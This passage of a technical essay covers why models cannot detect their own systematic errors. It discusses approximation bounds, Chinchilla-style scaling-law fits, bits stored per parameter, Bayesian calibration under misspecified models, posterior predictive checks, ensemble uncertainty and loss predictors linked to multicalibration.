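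In the running example, the only two candidate laws are a gravity-like attraction that weakens with the square of the distance and a spring-like pull that grows with distance. An object circling at a distance of 1 moves identically under both laws, so even a perfect recording of the orbit cannot distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 does distinguish them, because the spring-like pull initially accelerates it eight times as much as the gravity-like one does. This one experiment is enough for every tolerance, and repeating it only averages out measurement noise. With an infinite family of candidate laws, a finer tolerance may require new starting positions or new sensors.

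A bounded model is limited to one program chosen in advance, so the useful theorems for a network of fixed size are those that relate error to size.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower bound in *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (1989). For any method that uses n parameters, the worst error over all functions of d inputs with s derivatives of limited size is at least of the order of n^(−s/d). For one input and two derivatives, that is 1/n², or 1/n⁴ when squared, which matches the rate for straight pieces. With 20 inputs and two derivatives, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality.

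The theorem assumes that a small change in the target changes the parameters only slightly. Very deep networks can achieve a smaller error than the bound allows by violating this assumption, but they are still subject to the corresponding limit on bits. As in the million-facts example, every function in the class must be closely approximated by some setting of the memory. The number of bits this takes grows in proportion to (1/error)^(d/s) as the error shrinks.

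Andrew Barron's *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993) showed that some functions of many inputs need far fewer units. It uses a number C to measure how much rapid oscillation a function contains. A network with n units in one layer has a mean squared error of at most a constant times C²/n, whatever the number of inputs, d. For methods that combine n features fixed in advance, the worst squared error over the same functions is at least of the order of n^(−2/d). With 20 inputs, reducing that error tenfold takes ten billion times as many features, while a network needs only ten times as many units. But C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case little of the advantage remains.

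All these lower bounds describe the hardest function in a class. A particular target may be far easier to approximate, as x² is once the model has the right feature. Applying the bounds to a real system requires knowing how smooth the target is, and nobody knows this for a target like the next word of a text.

### What the size of a language model predicts

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

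L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

to their losses. In this formula N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are numbers that researchers choose to fit the results. The paper introduced a model called Chinchilla, and the formula often goes by that name.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing the five numbers. A computer starts from a guess and adjusts it to reduce the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, with a penalty that limits the influence of unusual runs. Because the result can depend on the starting guess, the computer repeats this from 4,500 guesses and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues also used a method that fits parabolas to groups of runs with equal computation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in that method.

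Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69 and a = 0.34. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from one of the published figures and, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), obtained E = 1.82 and a = 0.35. With an exponent of 0.35, using ten times as many parameters reduces the size term, A/N^a, to about 45% of its value. In the later fit, the size term is about 0.18 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 70 billion. Halving the term takes about seven times as many parameters, and reducing it to 1% of its value takes about 500,000 times as many. Like the error of the straight pieces, it is above zero at every finite size.

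The exponent is less certain than its reported precision implies, because researchers disagree about which parameters to count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a study by Pearce and Song in which including the embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens, raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Ten times as many parameters would leave 73% of the size term with the first exponent and 43% with the second.

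The size term can include both approximation error and optimisation error. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) shows that limited capacity alone can produce a scaling law in a simplified model, which predicts each token from the one before using random, fixed token representations. In real training, size has other effects. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models need fewer presentations of a sequence to memorise it. A small model may therefore have a higher loss partly because training stopped too soon, which is optimisation error.

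### Is E noise?

The value of E comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, since nobody has trained an infinitely large model on unlimited text. The fit therefore doesn't prove that E is the part of the loss no model could remove, although it is often described that way. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), for example, explains E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a perfect predictor.

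Even a perfect fit would show only the error that remains as models of one kind grow. In the straight-line example, extending the curve of errors to infinite data would give a constant of 0.0156, but the curve would not show that 0.0056 of it is approximation error. Language models in a single study usually share an architecture and a maximum length of text, and any error from these shared features is included in E.

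Limits on computation can have the same effect. If a model has too little computation to work out distant digits of pi, its loss on them would presumably stay near 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, as it would on random digits.

The estimates of E are also unstable. Hoffmann's and Besiroglu's fits give values of E that differ by more than 0.1, which is larger than the entire size term of a 70-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* added the same constant to every model's parameter count to roughly imitate different counting rules. Across the constants it tried, E rose from 1.565 to 1.897. The entropy of text cannot depend on how people count parameters, so at least some of these values are not that entropy.

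*Skaling* (2026) explains that this happens because most training runs provide little information about E, and the other fitted numbers can shift to make up for a wrong value. It tests a method that avoids estimating E, the loss floor. For each pair of runs where one used at least as many resources as the other and had a lower loss, the method fits the difference between their losses, in which E cancels. This reduced the error in predicting much larger runs from 2.46% to 0.79% on one collection of runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another.

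The other coefficients can vary even more. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted an E of 1.857 for text from Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text. Some difference is expected because some text is easier to predict. But for Wikipedia alone, A was about 239 with one selection of model and data sizes and over 4 million with another. The formula therefore summarizes results well at the sizes researchers tested but is a poor guide to the minimum possible error.

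### How many bits a parameter holds

The counting argument uses a model's size in bits, but developers usually report it in parameters. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so that is the figure to use in a proof. Experiments measure how much a parameter holds after training, using random data so that the model can't work out the answers from a pattern.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people with random birthdays, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. The facts about each person, excluding the name, contained about 47.6 bits of information. They wrote these facts as short biographies, trained models on them and calculated the stored bits from the probabilities the models gave to the right values. If there are 200 possible birthplaces, a model that gives the right one a probability of 1 has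 stored 7.6 bits, and a model that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of information per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and none stored more than 2.3. When they trained on each fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits of information per parameter.

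In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits per sequence. They gave each model more sequences until the total it memorised stopped rising. Models trained with 16-bit numbers memorised an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained with 32-bit numbers memorised 3.83, so doubling the precision added little capacity. They call these figures lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best parameter values.

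Later measurements range more widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found that models stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model and train separately. It measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, again as a lower bound. The amount stored per parameter evidently depends on the task, the architecture and the training.

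A newer study seems at first to contradict all of these. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random three-part facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", without a mistake. Its width (the number of values that represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the model's processing layer had just 4,617 parameters.

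Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or some 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters, which is more than a parameter can hold. The rest of the information is in the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for every entity and makes up 99% of this model. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, and the figure shows signs of levelling off. Their result shows that a narrow model can use a large table well, and it is consistent with the 2-bit estimate.

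A model with 31,250 parameters of 16 bits each has 500,000 bits, so it must get at least 11% of the answers about the million facts wrong. If training stores only 2 bits per parameter, the model holds 62,500 bits about the facts, and the same formula gives at least 35%. The 11% figure is a mathematical limit for any such model, while the 35% figure is an estimate for models trained as they are today and could be lowered by better training or a different architecture.

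Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on up to 28,672 random facts, each linking an invented name to a digit, using adapters of three sizes. With the smallest adapter, the error on these facts rose from 5% for 512 facts to 88% for all 28,672, close to the 90% that guessing would give. At 8,192 facts, the error was 70% with the smallest adapter and 10.5% with the largest. They take these results as support for their theory, but warn that an adapter's size is only a stand-in for its capacity in bits.

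The smallest adapter was far from full by the standards of the other experiments. It had about 3 million parameters, based on the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, and the 28,672 facts contain only about 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. The model was trained on each fact just 20 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 presentations to reach 2 bits per parameter. Most of the error was therefore probably optimisation error, which longer training could have reduced without additional memory.

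The amount of training can also matter more than model size for the facts people ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Larger collections of facts can exceed that capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters, assuming 100 passes through the data.

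Real training text also contains a lot of junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they put a special marker at the start of the useful text, much as a web address identifies its source, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk. The model had the same number of parameters in both cases, so its size did not force the additional errors it made without the marker.

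## What a model cannot tell about its own errors from the inside

The storage experiments counted errors by comparing a model's answers with the right ones. People who use a model seldom have the right answers, so they look at its confidence instead, which may be a probability, the agreement among several models, or a percentage that a language model writes beside its answer. Confidence can be a good guide to error if the model class contains the target. But it is weak evidence that the class does contain the target, because a model calculates its confidence only from the possibilities in the class.

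### Two wrong coins

Suppose a Bayesian program has to learn the probability that a coin lands heads. Its only two candidates are 0.4 and 0.7, and it starts by treating them as equally probable. The coin is fair, so both candidates are wrong.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.4. About one in seven runs of 100 tosses has enough heads to put 0.7 ahead, but the average natural logarithm of the odds is 6.7, which also corresponds to about 800 to 1. After 200 heads in 400 tosses, the odds are about 400 billion to 1.

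These odds only compare the two candidates with each other. Their probabilities must add up to one, so 0.4 gains whatever 0.7 loses. The program would also be almost certain of 0.4 after 400 tosses if the heads probability really were 0.4, so its near-certainty hardly helps to show whether its model class is right.

Counting the heads helps test whether 0.4 is right. A coin with a heads probability of 0.4 gives 160 heads in 400 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.8. The 200 heads are four standard deviations above that average, and the chance of getting at least that many is about 1 in 30,000. This calculation uses the same tosses as the odds did, but it measures how well 0.4 predicts them, not how much better it predicts them than 0.7 does. It also takes many tosses to reveal a problem. After 100 tosses, 50 heads are only two standard deviations above the expected 40,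 though the odds already favor 0.4 over 0.7 by 800 to 1.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that adding a third candidate, "none of the above", is more than a small technical correction. The program can't use the new candidate until somebody specifies how probable it makes each possible set of data, and that choice can change the results a lot. For example, suppose the third candidate is a coin whose heads probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has the same prior as the 0.4 candidate, it leads that candidate by about 220 to 1 after 200 heads in 400 tosses. With a thousandth of that prior, it is still behind. It also assumes that the tosses are independent, so it can't represent a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

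### Convergence to the nearest wrong model

Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that when none of the candidates is true, the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the data) eventually concentrates on a particular set of them, under certain conditions. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that these are the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the probability that the candidate gives it.

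For a fair coin and a candidate with heads probability q, the divergence per toss is

−½ ln(4q(1 − q)),

which is 0.020 for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7. The difference, 0.067, is the average amount by which each toss raises the logarithm of the odds. Over 100 tosses it adds up to 6.7, as before. Any difference above zero eventually produces near-certainty, however bad the better candidate is.

The law of large numbers is enough to prove this for a finite list of coins. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much larger classes. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which that result needs extra assumptions. Berk showed that the posterior need not settle if several candidates are equally close to the truth. That is why the program in the earlier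 example, which considered only 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin, kept switching between the two.

The nearest candidate in this sense may not be the one a user would choose. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.1 and the candidates are 0.01 and 0.25. Someone estimating the frequency of heads would prefer 0.01, which is off by 0.09, to 0.25, which is off by 0.15. But heads are so improbable under 0.01 that ten heads in 100 tosses favour 0.25 by about 1,300 to 1. Gelman and Shalizi note that the favoured candidate may not even give the best predictions, since that depends on how one scores them.

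In the straight-line example, suppose a Bayesian program considers every straight line with normally distributed noise of unknown size. As the data grows, its estimates converge to the line x − 1/6 and a noise variance of 0.0156. That variance includes the approximation error because the program can only treat the curve's departure from the line as noise. Its uncertainty about the line shrinks towards zero, but the line stays 1/6 too low at both ends.

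### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster assigns zero probability to being wrong in this way in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the rules of probability, so that no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose.

Each day, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, using everything known so far, including how earlier forecasts turned out. A tester then selects days by any rule that uses only information available before each day, such as "all days" or "days with a forecast near 30%". The tester compares the share of selected days on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. If the rule never stops selecting days, the forecaster assigns probability one to the event that this gap shrinks to zero, and so is certain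 of being calibrated in the long run.

In the proof, a coherent forecaster's errors are like winnings in a game it considers fair. Each selected day's score is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's own probability of rain given the past, so under those probabilities the expected score is always zero. Scores on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The gap is the average of n scores, so its variance is at most 1/(4n). Over 10,000 days, its standard deviation is at most 0.005.

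To prove that the average score goes to zero with probability one, Dawid divides the first score by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this running total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = π²/24. By the martingale convergence theorem, the running total of a fair game with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a standard result about such sums, then implies that the average score goes to zero.

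Every probability in the proof is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what the forecaster expects, not what will happen. The program with two wrong coins is coherent. Before the first toss, it assigns probability 1 to heads coming up either 40% or 70% of the time and to its forecasts approaching the right figure. Heads actually come up half the time and the forecasts approach 0.4, so a gap of 0.1 remains permanently. The program gave this outcome a probability of zero, which conditioning on more tosses cannot raise. Joseph Kadane's comment, published with Dawid's paper, gives a simpler example of a coherent forecaster, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

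A coherent forecaster can't use evidence of miscalibration to correct their forecasts. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a probability of one half of exceeding it, and that the maximum exceeds it on 80 days out of 100. A fair coin would give 80 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in a billion tries, so an outsider would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But the forecaster already knew about the earlier misses when giving each new probability of one half. Raising the forecasts because of those misses would mean giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information, so Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates is incoherent.

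Dawid thinks this counts against the theory of coherence, not against recalibrating. People modify or discard a statistical system for medical diagnosis when its predictions conflict with the outcomes. He argues that forecasters should treat their own probabilities just as tentatively, though he admits that nothing guarantees better results.

Kadane did not find the certainty unreasonable, because it concerns the infinitely distant future. He also asked which finite run of data should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite run contradicts a claim about a limit. Dawid's paper suggests choosing in advance a finite event that the forecaster considers very improbable, and distrusting the forecasts if it happens. The count of 200 heads is such a test.

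Under mild conditions, a Bayesian whose model class contains the true process will become calibrated in fact as well as in expectation, so lasting miscalibration discredits the entire class. Passing a calibration test proves much less. For example, a program that assumes independent tosses and starts with all heads probabilities equally likely will seem calibrated on a coin that strictly alternates, because its forecasts approach one half and half the tosses are heads. But if the test selects only tosses that follow a head, the forecasts are still near one half and none of the tosses are heads.

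### How often the certainty is misplaced

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) shows that every forecasting system fails even a weak form of calibration on almost all possible futures, in the topologist's sense of "almost all". A future here is an infinite record of snowy and snowless days. The weak form requires only that the average score go to zero on the days with a forecast of at least 50% and on the days with a lower one. David Oakes had already proved in 1985 that no system achieves this on every record.

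A set of records is nowhere dense if every finite beginning of a record can be extended to a longer finite beginning that no record in the set starts with. A set is meagre if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. Topologists call a property typical if the records that lack it form a meagre set.

Belot's proof uses a game in which two players build a record by taking turns to add as many days as they like. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished record out of the set. On each turn, the second player adds a day with snow if the forecast is below 50% and a day without snow otherwise, so each day she adds has a score at least 1/2 away from zero. She continues until the average score in one of the two groups of days is at least 1/4 away from zero, then ends her turn. This never takes more than three times as many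 days as the record already contains.

The first player can move the average back toward zero on the next turn, but the second player can always push it away again, so it never settles at zero. There are only countably many computable forecasting systems, and a countable union of meagre sets is still meagre, so all of these systems fail on a typical record. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires forecasters to be certain they will succeed, even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities.

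Whether success is rare depends on how one measures the size of a set of possibilities. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one, yet the sequences in which this happens form a meagre set, which is small in the topological sense. By the topological standard, it would therefore be immodest to be certain that a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run.

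In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) use this example against a companion paper in which Belot makes the same complaint about theorems showing that Bayesians converge to the truth. They add that if every meagre set had to have probability zero, one would have to be certain that the share of heads will keep swinging forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. No data could change that opinion, so the standard for modesty would itself require a dogmatic belief.

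Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot doesn't need such a strong standard. He objects that Bayesian theory forbids people to give any positive probability to failing, even where doubt seems reasonable, so he only has to show that the doubt should be permissible.

### A reply that gives up an axiom

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in "Bayesian Humility" (2016) that the prohibition comes from one axiom, countable additivity, and that Bayesians can do without it. Under this axiom, if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, rejected the axiom because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Some ticket must win, so the tickets' probabilities would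 have to sum to one, but equal probabilities sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is above zero. Finite additivity alone allows each ticket to have a probability of zero while the probability that some ticket wins is one.

Without the axiom, a coin's long-run frequency of heads can also differ from the heads probability that fits every finite run. In Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues describe it, two possibilities are equally likely: either every finite run looks as if the heads probability were 0.1 and the long-run frequency is 0.9, or the other way round. After a record of about 10% heads, a program with these probabilities comes to assign a high probability to a long-run frequency of 0.9. It therefore goes wrong on any record whose long-run frequency is 0.1, because the share of heads in such a record eventually stays near 10%. The program gives such records a probability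 of one half, which Elga counts as humility.

Cisewski and colleagues dispute that. At every stage, the program treats it as certain that the coin has not yet switched to its long-run behaviour, so it never predicts the data that would mislead it. It still assigns a probability close to 1 to reaching the right answer, however many tosses it has processed.

Nielsen and Stewart defend the general strategy with a stronger result. A forecaster can keep all its probabilities for finite runs and extend them, without countable additivity, so that every topologically large way of failing in the limit has a probability above zero. This answers the objection that Bayesian theory forbids doubt, but the doubt makes little practical difference because every forecast about a finite run stays the same. The bound on the gap over 10,000 days needs only finite sums, so a forecaster who gives up countable additivity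 is still almost certain in advance that the gap will be below 0.03.

None of these replies makes a model's confidence better evidence about its model class. The standard of modesty that Cisewski and colleagues prefer, that shared evidence should resolve disagreements, doesn't either. They rely on David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem that if two Bayesians agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their opinions will merge as they see the same data.

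The theorem is a good answer to the charge that Bayesian conclusions merely reflect starting opinions, but programs that come to agree can still be wrong. Suppose two programs consider only 0.4 and 0.7 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. One starts with odds of 100 to 1 for 0.4, and the other with 100 to 1 for 0.7. After 200 heads in 400 tosses, both favour 0.4 by about 4 billion to 1 or more, although the true probability is 0.5.

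### Checking a model against data it could have produced

Gelman and Shalizi argue that Bayesian statistics needs a step outside the posterior. They compare the statistician to an employer who can't take an employee's reports at face value. The Bayesian program assumes that one of its candidates is the exact truth, and the statistician, who knows better, has to find out how much harm the assumption does. The method they recommend is the posterior predictive check:

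1. Draw a setting of the parameters from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one with that setting.
3. Calculate some summary of the simulated data, such as the number of heads.
4. Repeat this many times and see where the same summary of the real data falls among the simulated values.

For the program with two wrong coins, nearly every simulated set comes from a heads probability of 0.4, so only about 1 in 30,000 has 200 or more heads. The check doesn't require a better model. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury showed that Newtonian theory had problems before anyone had a replacement.

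They also describe a case from their own work on American voters. They first fitted a model in which states differed in how Republican they were but income had the same effect on votes everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed a poor fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state. In the new model, the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they turned to ethnic groups after the 2008 election, that model failed its checks too, so they added curves. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

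A check can find only errors that affect the chosen summary. The program that starts with all heads probabilities equally likely always passes a check on the number of heads, because it adjusts its heads probability to match that number. But if the coin strictly alternates, 400 tosses contain 399 switches between heads and tails, while the program's simulated sets contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A check on switches therefore fails by 20 standard deviations.

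The straight-line example has the same weakness. With plenty of data, the line and its estimated noise give 95% intervals of about ±0.24 around the line. These intervals contain 95% of the outcomes overall, so a check of overall coverage passes, but they contain only 78% at either end of the range. With 1,000 data points, the hundred or so below x = 0.1 have an average residual of about +0.12. The model predicts an average near zero with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a check on this region fails by more than nine standard deviations.

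Passing a check is only as informative as the check is severe, meaning that the model would probably fail it if the error were present. Gelman and Shalizi take the term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Some statisticians complain that posterior predictive checks are not severe enough, partly because they test the model on data it has already been fitted to. With enough data, though, almost any model of social behaviour will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi accept this because they want to know how a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they need.

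A computer could run such checks automatically. The system as a whole could then detect errors that its posterior can't reveal, but only if it has a record of outcomes and a way of choosing summaries that isn't simply copied from the model's assumptions.

### Agreement among models with the same error

Developers often train several models, called an ensemble, for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. This detects errors that differ between models, but not errors that all of them make.

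In the earlier example, everyone who fitted a straight line to their own sample from the noisy parabola made such an error. The table gives the error the lines share on average and the standard deviation of their predictions around their mean, for two sample sizes.

| Input x | Target | Average prediction | Shared error | Spread with 100 points each | Spread with 10,000 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
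| 0 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | +0.083 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 | −0.167 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |

At the ends, the shared error is six times the spread when each line is fitted to 100 points and about 60 times the spread when each is fitted to 10,000. More data brings the lines closer together there but doesn't make them more accurate. The spread also doesn't rank the errors correctly, since it is larger at x = 0.21, where the lines are right on average, than at x = 0.5, where they are all too high.

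Averaging the predictions doesn't help either, because the average of any number of straight lines is another straight line. Averaging does help with some other model classes. A function with a single step can't follow a curve closely, but the average of many such functions can have many steps, so an ensemble of them may have a smaller approximation error than any of its members. The disagreement among the members still wouldn't measure the remaining error.

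### Uncertainty estimates that leave out bias

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, make a related criticism of most standard methods for measuring a neural network's uncertainty. These methods train several networks or approximate a Bayesian posterior to produce a collection of predictions, each with a mean and a noise variance. They then split the total variance into the average of the noise variances, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means, which counts as epistemic uncertainty.

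Neither part separately identifies a systematic error. If all the predictions are too low by the same amount, the variance between them is unaffected and the error is counted as noise. For instance, keeping the line x − 1/6 and estimating the noise variance from outcomes at x = 0 gives about 0.038. The true noise variance there is 0.010, and the other 0.028 is the square of the line's error.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the target oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. On the left, the networks failed to follow the oscillations, and the ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated its epistemic uncertainty.

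Some researchers attribute most bias in modern networks to regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They consider approximation error less important because it vanishes for networks that can approximate any function. But a bounded network has a fixed size, so it can have both kinds of bias, and its estimates of its own error omit both.

The methods also miss part of the variation they are supposed to measure. Networks trained on one data set can't be used to measure how different the predictions would have been with other data. In the straight-line example, all members of an ensemble trained on one data set would make the same predictions, because the formula for the best fit gives them the same line. To measure the full variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 artificial data sets and trained ten networks on each. The ordinary ensemble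 of ten networks gave a lower estimate than this, as did all the other methods they tested, including ensembles whose members train on different random resamples of the data.

Because the estimates leave out some sources of error, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating them as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. They advise developers to measure bias separately, using expert knowledge or outcomes that the model did not see in training. They also mention training a second model to predict the first one's errors, which can detect bias because the second model learns from actual errors.

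## Predicting where a model will be wrong

A model that learns to predict another model's errors is a loss predictor. For each input, it estimates how large the first model's loss will be. Training one takes recorded outcomes and four steps:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes that the first model did not use in training.
2. Calculate the first model's loss on each of them.
3. Fit a second model that predicts this loss from the information available about the case.
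4. Compare the predicted losses with the actual ones on further new cases.

A model that predicts a network's errors has to learn from cases outside the network's training data, because a large network can memorise that data. The network's loss on its training data is then close to zero, and an error predictor trained on those losses would predict almost no error anywhere. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains its error predictor only on errors from outside the training data.

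Developers use loss predictors to decide which inputs need more training data and which questions to pass to a stronger model or leave unanswered. Segment Anything, a popular model that outlines objects in images, includes a loss predictor that estimates how well each outline overlaps the true one.

A model's predicted probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss, so a separate loss predictor is useful only if it improves on that estimate. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) find that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this is possible only if the probabilities contain errors that could be corrected with the information the loss predictor uses.

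### What a probability implies about its own loss

Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability the model gives it. The squared loss is (y − p)². If p is right, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise, so its average is p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call this estimate of the loss the self-entropy predictor and use it as their baseline. A loss predictor forecasts the actual losses, and its advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than the baseline's.

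Suppose a model gives every member of a group a probability of 0.7. If that probability were correct, the expected squared loss would be 0.21, but the recorded losses average 0.25. The loss is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so an average of 0.25 means the event happened 60% of the time. Changing the prediction to 0.6 lowers the average loss to 0.24. The correction can be worked out from the average loss alone, though it takes about 100 cases before the 0.04 difference between expected and recorded loss amounts to two standard errors.

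Suppose the model also gives 0.7 to a second group of the same size, where the event happens 80% of the time. The average loss there is 0.17. Across both groups, the event happens 70% of the time and the average loss is 0.21, as the model implies. A loss predictor that receives only the prediction must give both groups the same estimate, so it cannot beat the baseline. One that also receives the input can tell the groups apart and predict 0.25 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Its advantage is 0.04², or 0.0016.

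This model is calibrated overall but not multicalibrated, because its predictions are wrong within each group. Predicting 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for the other, instead of 0.7 for both, would lower the average loss from 0.21 to 0.20.

Some loss predictors also receive a representation of the input, meaning a list of numbers that some model has computed from it. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish internal representations, such as the values in the last layers of the first model, from external ones, which may come from a different model or a human expert. The input fully determines an internal representation, so a powerful loss predictor could compute it again, but receiving it can help a small one. An external representation may contain information that cannot be computed from the input.

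### Why beating the baseline reveals a calibration failure

The equivalence rests on an identity. For squared loss, the difference between the actual loss and the model's own estimate is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The model's output determines 1 − 2p, so predicting the left side better than the model does requires predicting something about the residual, y − p. A multicalibrated model's residuals average zero in every group in the collection, so membership in those groups does not help predict the residual.

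In the theorem, a weighting rule gives each case a weight between −1 and 1 based on the information available about it. Each rule produces an average, over all cases, of the weight times the residual. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of this average among the permitted rules.

A loss predictor with an advantage of a gives such a weighting. The weight is 1 − 2p times the difference between the predictor's estimate of the loss and the model's own estimate, and the weighted residuals then average at least a/2. In the two groups above, the weights are −0.016 and +0.016 and the residuals average −0.1 and +0.1, so the weighted residuals average 0.0016, twice the guaranteed 0.0008. Conversely, if the weighted residuals average b under a weighting of this form, that weighting gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least b².

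Because the theorem's bound squares the multicalibration error, a small advantage can coexist with a much larger error. Suppose the best available loss predictor has an advantage of only 0.0001, and the available predictors include blends of a loss predictor with the model's own estimate. The theorem then allows a multicalibration error anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.01.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration as a test that compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the model's own probabilities. A model is calibrated if nobody who receives only its predictions and a set of outcomes can tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. It is multicalibrated if knowing who belongs to which group doesn't help. In the example, simulated outcomes would show a rate of 70% in both groups, while the real rates are 60% and 80%.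 A loss predictor that beats the baseline has found such a difference.

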